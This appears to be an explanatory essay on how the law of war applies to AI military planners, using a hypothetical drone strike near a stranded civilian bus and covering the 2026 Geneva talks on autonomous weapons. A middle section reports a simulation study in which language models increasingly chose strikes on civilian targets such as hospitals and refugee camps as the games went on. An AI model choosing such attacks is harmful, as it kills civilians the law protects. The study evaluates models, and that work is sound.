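The law of war binds every army, unlike a supplier's contract. It has no special rule for AI planners, but its general rules on attacks apply whatever weapon or software an army uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the three most relevant here: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts versions of all three rules as binding on its forces.

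*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees" of the law of war. An AI planner therefore can't obey or break that law. Compliance depends on whether the people who rely on the planner's orders have done what the law requires of them.

### A lawful strike and a late bus

Suppose that at 2:00 pm a commander approves a plan to destroy a missile launcher in an empty quarry. Armed drones will reach it at 2:40. At 2:25 a bus carrying 30 people out of a nearby village breaks down beside the launcher.

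The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The launcher meets this test before and after the bus arrives. A planner can help by checking each proposed target against intelligence records. A commander who named this launcher has made the choice the rule requires.

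A commander who approved only a general plan, such as destroying all launchers in the district, has chosen a category of target and left the remaining targeting decisions to software. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. This can be lawful, but only if the commander has good grounds to expect the software to recognise launchers correctly in that district on that day.

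Some objects also change legal status. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, warns about this in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus can stop being a lawful target as soon as the last soldier gets off, whereas a launcher remains a military object wherever it goes, so a target list approved in the morning is much less reliable for buses than for launchers.

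Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The expected harm in the quarry was close to zero at 2:00, but at 2:25 it could be 30 deaths. Whether that is excessive depends on the advantage, which would be large if the launcher were about to fire at a city and small if it had run out of missiles. In the rest of this example, the launcher has no missiles left, so the strike has become unlawful.

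A planner could estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and the US military already uses such estimates to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Drinkall cites, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. A validator could easily enforce a threshold like this. But an attack could pass the threshold and still be unlawful, because one expected to kill 29 civilians would pass even if it gained almost nothing. The commander's approval at 2:00 doesn't settle whether the attack is lawful either, because the commander weighed the value of hitting the launcher against the harm of striking an empty quarry.

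Under the rule on precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. An AI planner could help with the first duty by comparing dozens of combinations of weapon, direction and time of day to find one that spares a nearby house, while a hurried human staff might consider three. The duty to cancel or suspend is harder to meet because it lasts until the strike, and the commander who approved the plan may have turned to something else by then.

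### Who has to notice the bus

Even with a camera pointed at the quarry, the strike will stop only if software or a person recognises that the bus changes the attack, the warning reaches someone or something with the authority to cancel, and the cancellation reaches the drones in time.

Recognition software that looks only for launchers would report a launcher with high confidence and leave out the bus. Developers would have to train it to report people and civilian vehicles too, and the planner would have to treat such a report as a reason to reconsider the strike. Even then, software can detect a bus more easily than it can judge the launcher's military value.

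At degree 2, nobody has to check the quarry again after the commander approves the order, unless the army requires a separate approval just before the strike. At degree 3, the planner might react to the bus faster than an officer could. An army could use this speed safely by allowing the planner to cancel attacks on its own but not to start them. If it cancelled an attack by mistake, the launcher would survive, which is usually a smaller loss than the deaths of 30 civilians.

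A recall can work only if the drone is still far enough from its target and the radio link is intact. A drone flying at 30 metres a second is almost three minutes from a target five kilometres away, but only ten seconds from one at 300 metres. If jamming has cut the link, the recall will not arrive. Designers could instead make the drone turn away unless it receives a fresh confirmation in the last minute. That would protect the passengers, but an enemy could then use jammers to turn drones away from every launcher.

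The law requires only feasible precautions, so an army could argue that jamming left it no feasible way to recall the drones. That defence would be reasonable in an empty desert. Near a village that people are fleeing, the commander should have expected civilians on the road and had to consider them before launching a weapon that might be impossible to stop. An army also can't avoid its duty to cancel an attack by choosing not to check the target. If the drones could easily have sent back a picture of the quarry but the army switched the camera off to save bandwidth, it has probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

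Armies already fire shells that they can't recall, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for a bus to drive into the target area. Drones that search for half an hour leave much more time, and the longer they fly, the less the person who approved the attack could have known about what they will hit.

### How often language models chose civilian targets

Toby Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether language models would choose targets that the law protects. He adapted the crisis simulation that Rivera and colleagues used to study escalation. One model played all six fictional countries for 14 days after one of them launched a surprise attack on its neighbour. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three of 30 actions. Half were non-violent, such as waiting, opening peace talks or imposing sanctions. The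 other 15 were strikes on military targets, civilian targets or "dual-use" targets, such as power plants and railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Share of days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | The same, days 10–14 |
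|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (Meta) | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 0% | 12.7% |

The percentages in the first column look alarming partly because each simulation offered many chances to go wrong. Six countries with three actions a day could make 252 choices in 14 days. LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4% of that maximum, though an army could not accept that rate for deliberate attacks on hospitals.

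The dual-use strikes are harder to judge. The law of war has no dual-use category, so a power plant either is a military objective at the time of the attack or it isn't. Many of these strikes might have been lawful after a proper assessment of the harm to civilians, but the simulation did not include one. The three models did not differ significantly in how often they chose dual-use strikes.

The rise over time matters most for a planner that would run a long operation. Gemini chose no civilian targets in the first four days, so a short test would have shown no problem. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from an average of 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference.

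Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, since half of them were strikes. The list also described consequences. The entry for attacking a refugee camp, for example, mentioned "extensive civilian harm", so a model that chose it had not misidentified the camp. The study therefore measures how readily models choose to attack civilians more than how well they recognise them. Developers can remove "hospital" from a planner's list of permitted targets, but that wouldn't protect a hospital that the planner had labelled as a command post.

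The casualty figures are rough. For each type of target, Drinkall averaged the deaths in three of the deadliest recent attacks he could find, so a hospital strike scored 210, based on attacks that killed 60, 100 and 471 people. One list of civilian targets in his paper includes a commercial airport, while another has a school instead. No people played the game for comparison, and newer versions have since replaced all three commercial models. The results best support the conclusion that models differ in this respect, which is a reason to test any model similarly before using it in a planner.

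### Who answers for the strike on the quarry

Suppose nobody cancels the attack, and the drones destroy the launcher and kill everyone on the bus. Investigators could look at four parties, and each would have a plausible defence.

| Party | Part in the strike | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approved the plan at 2:00 | The quarry was empty at the time |
| Operator | Watched the drones and could have stopped them | The screen showed no warning, or showed it too late |
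| Developer | Built software that did not report the bus | The military had tested and accepted it |
| State | Bought the planner and used it in a war | The deaths were an accident, not a violation |

All four defences could be true at once. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap", which Drinkall traces to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Criminal law widens the gap, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and nobody in this example wanted to kill the passengers. Under the protocol, commanders can be responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they had reason to expect them and did nothing. But an AI planner can't commit a crime, so that rule doesn't fit well. Suing the developer would be difficult too. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling protects military contractors from many claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably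 precise specifications and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

Drinkall also describes "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect act by blaming an algorithm. A commander could do this even without a real responsibility gap. If the AI planner recommended the attack and the officer merely agreed, each person in the headquarters can blame the software.

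Defenders of the existing law reply that a machine goes to war only when people send it. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and victims don't have to show that any particular soldier meant to break the law. Those members include the commander who launched the drones and the officers who approved the planner. A commander who sends a weapon into a populated area without understanding how it chooses targets can be personally responsible, much like one who fires unguided rockets at a town.

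They can also point out that it was often unclear who was to blame before AI planners existed. The preliminary inquiry into the missile strike on the girls' school in Minab attributed it to old coordinates. Even if no AI was involved, it would be difficult to decide who should have updated the record and whether failing to do so was a crime.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. State responsibility can provide an apology or compensation, while the gap argument is mainly about holding a person to account. The defenders are right that the law already requires the state to pay compensation, although victims of war seldom have a court where they can force a foreign state to pay. Their argument that a person can also be held to account is strong when a commander was reckless, but much weaker when an AI planner with a good test record fails in a way that nobody expected.

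An army could narrow the gap in responsibility by making one officer responsible for everything an AI planner orders. This would be fair only if that officer could see what the planner was doing, had time to stop it and could refuse to use it. Otherwise the officer would take the blame for decisions they couldn't control. Investigators would also need a record of what the drone's sensors showed, what the planner received and when each person saw a warning.

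### The argument from dignity

Some opponents would object to the strike even if the planner had followed every rule and investigators could always find the person responsible, because they believe a machine should not decide to kill a human being. Drinkall finds two separate claims in this argument. One is that killing by calculation treats people as objects, and the other is that a decision about someone's life must come from a person who has thought about it and can answer for it.

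Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic argued in a 2021 briefing paper that robots lack compassion and mercy and "cannot understand the inherent worth of human life", according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. A soldier who sees a frightened teenager with a rifle can decide not to fire, even when the law would allow shooting, but software would hold fire only if someone had programmed or trained it to.

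Critics reply that an artillery shell doesn't understand the worth of human life either, and that a crew firing at coordinates never sees the people it kills. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, because they don't act out of fear or revenge. If an AI planner halved civilian deaths, rejecting it to protect the victims' dignity would mean letting more civilians die.

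Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that a person chose where to fire the shell, while an autonomous weapon makes part of that choice. This distinction is fair, but it matters less when the target is an object such as an unoccupied radar, because selecting it is not a decision to kill anyone. The objection is strongest when software selects people, and it also applies to some planners that never send an order. If a planner ranks suspected fighters by name and an officer approves each name within seconds, very little human thought goes into the decision.

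### What the Red Cross wants to forbid

The ICRC similarly distinguishes between people and objects. In August 2026 it proposed adding two rules to a draft text that governments were discussing in Geneva. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target description represents people. The other would limit all remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

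The ICRC's reasons are mostly practical. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

Limiting a planner to military objects would be fairly easy to do in software. A validator could allow orders against launchers and reject orders against buses, bridges and houses, even if soldiers were using them. The army would have to leave those attacks to people. However, the rule would not have saved the passengers in the quarry, because the launcher was a permitted target and the bus was next to it. Protecting them would still depend on proportionality and on someone cancelling the strike.

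### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, which take decisions by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the parties did agree in 2019 that humans must remain responsible at all times for the use of autonomous weapons.

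By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted a weaker version on 4 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch said references to explainability and traceability also disappeared. Without traceable decisions, investigators would find it much harder to learn why nobody stopped the strike on the quarry. The adopted text still states that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control.

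In October, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the subject. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, said 163 states used it to call for negotiating an instrument. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but it can't force any country to accept a treaty.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise that gives members two years to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but leaves open whether it will be legally binding. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president explained that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

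About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. That figure is consistent with the 163 states in New York, because a country can support talks on an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

The opponents behaved differently. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that diplomats told The Guardian Russia deliberately delayed the talks, while the American delegation looked for wording everyone could accept. Russia has traditionally refused to accept limits in advance. The United States argued in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law already requires and encourage responsible behaviour. Some delegates in November also considered the existing law sufficient.

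Supporters of a treaty believe these weapons create problems that were not anticipated when the existing rules were written. The ICRC contrasts these unpredictable weapons with a bullet, which follows a distinct path after someone fires it. Brazil joined six other countries in proposing immediate negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

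The supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention without the countries that object, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. This would avoid the veto, but the treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. For now, the only text that might bind those two countries is the one under discussion within the convention, and they have a strong say over it.

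### Would the new rules cover a planner?

The *Rolling text* (December 2025), the working draft of the GGE on LAWS expert group, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. A planner alone could not meet this description because it has no weapon. A planner that sends targets directly to armed drones probably could, since the two would work as one system even if different companies had made them.

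On the last day of the September talks, the group's chair said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Like the US definition of an autonomous weapon, the description covers a system that picks its own targets from a class of objects, but may not cover one that attacks only a specific group of targets chosen by people. An order to destroy every launcher in the district would therefore bring the planner and its drones under the rules.

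Like the definition CSIS proposed for the US directive, the emphasis on capability could cover even some systems that an army keeps at degree 2. Governments that want to use planners will probably resist this reading. Türkiye has already recorded its view that references to human control don't require constant direct control, and that weapons may act on their own within limits a person authorised beforehand. A commander who approved only the general plan for the quarry could make the same argument.

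A planner that only suggests targets to human staff would still fall outside the description. The requirement that came closest to addressing such planners was for people to review targets identified by AI. It was deleted, and its supporters have until 2028 to restore it to the text.
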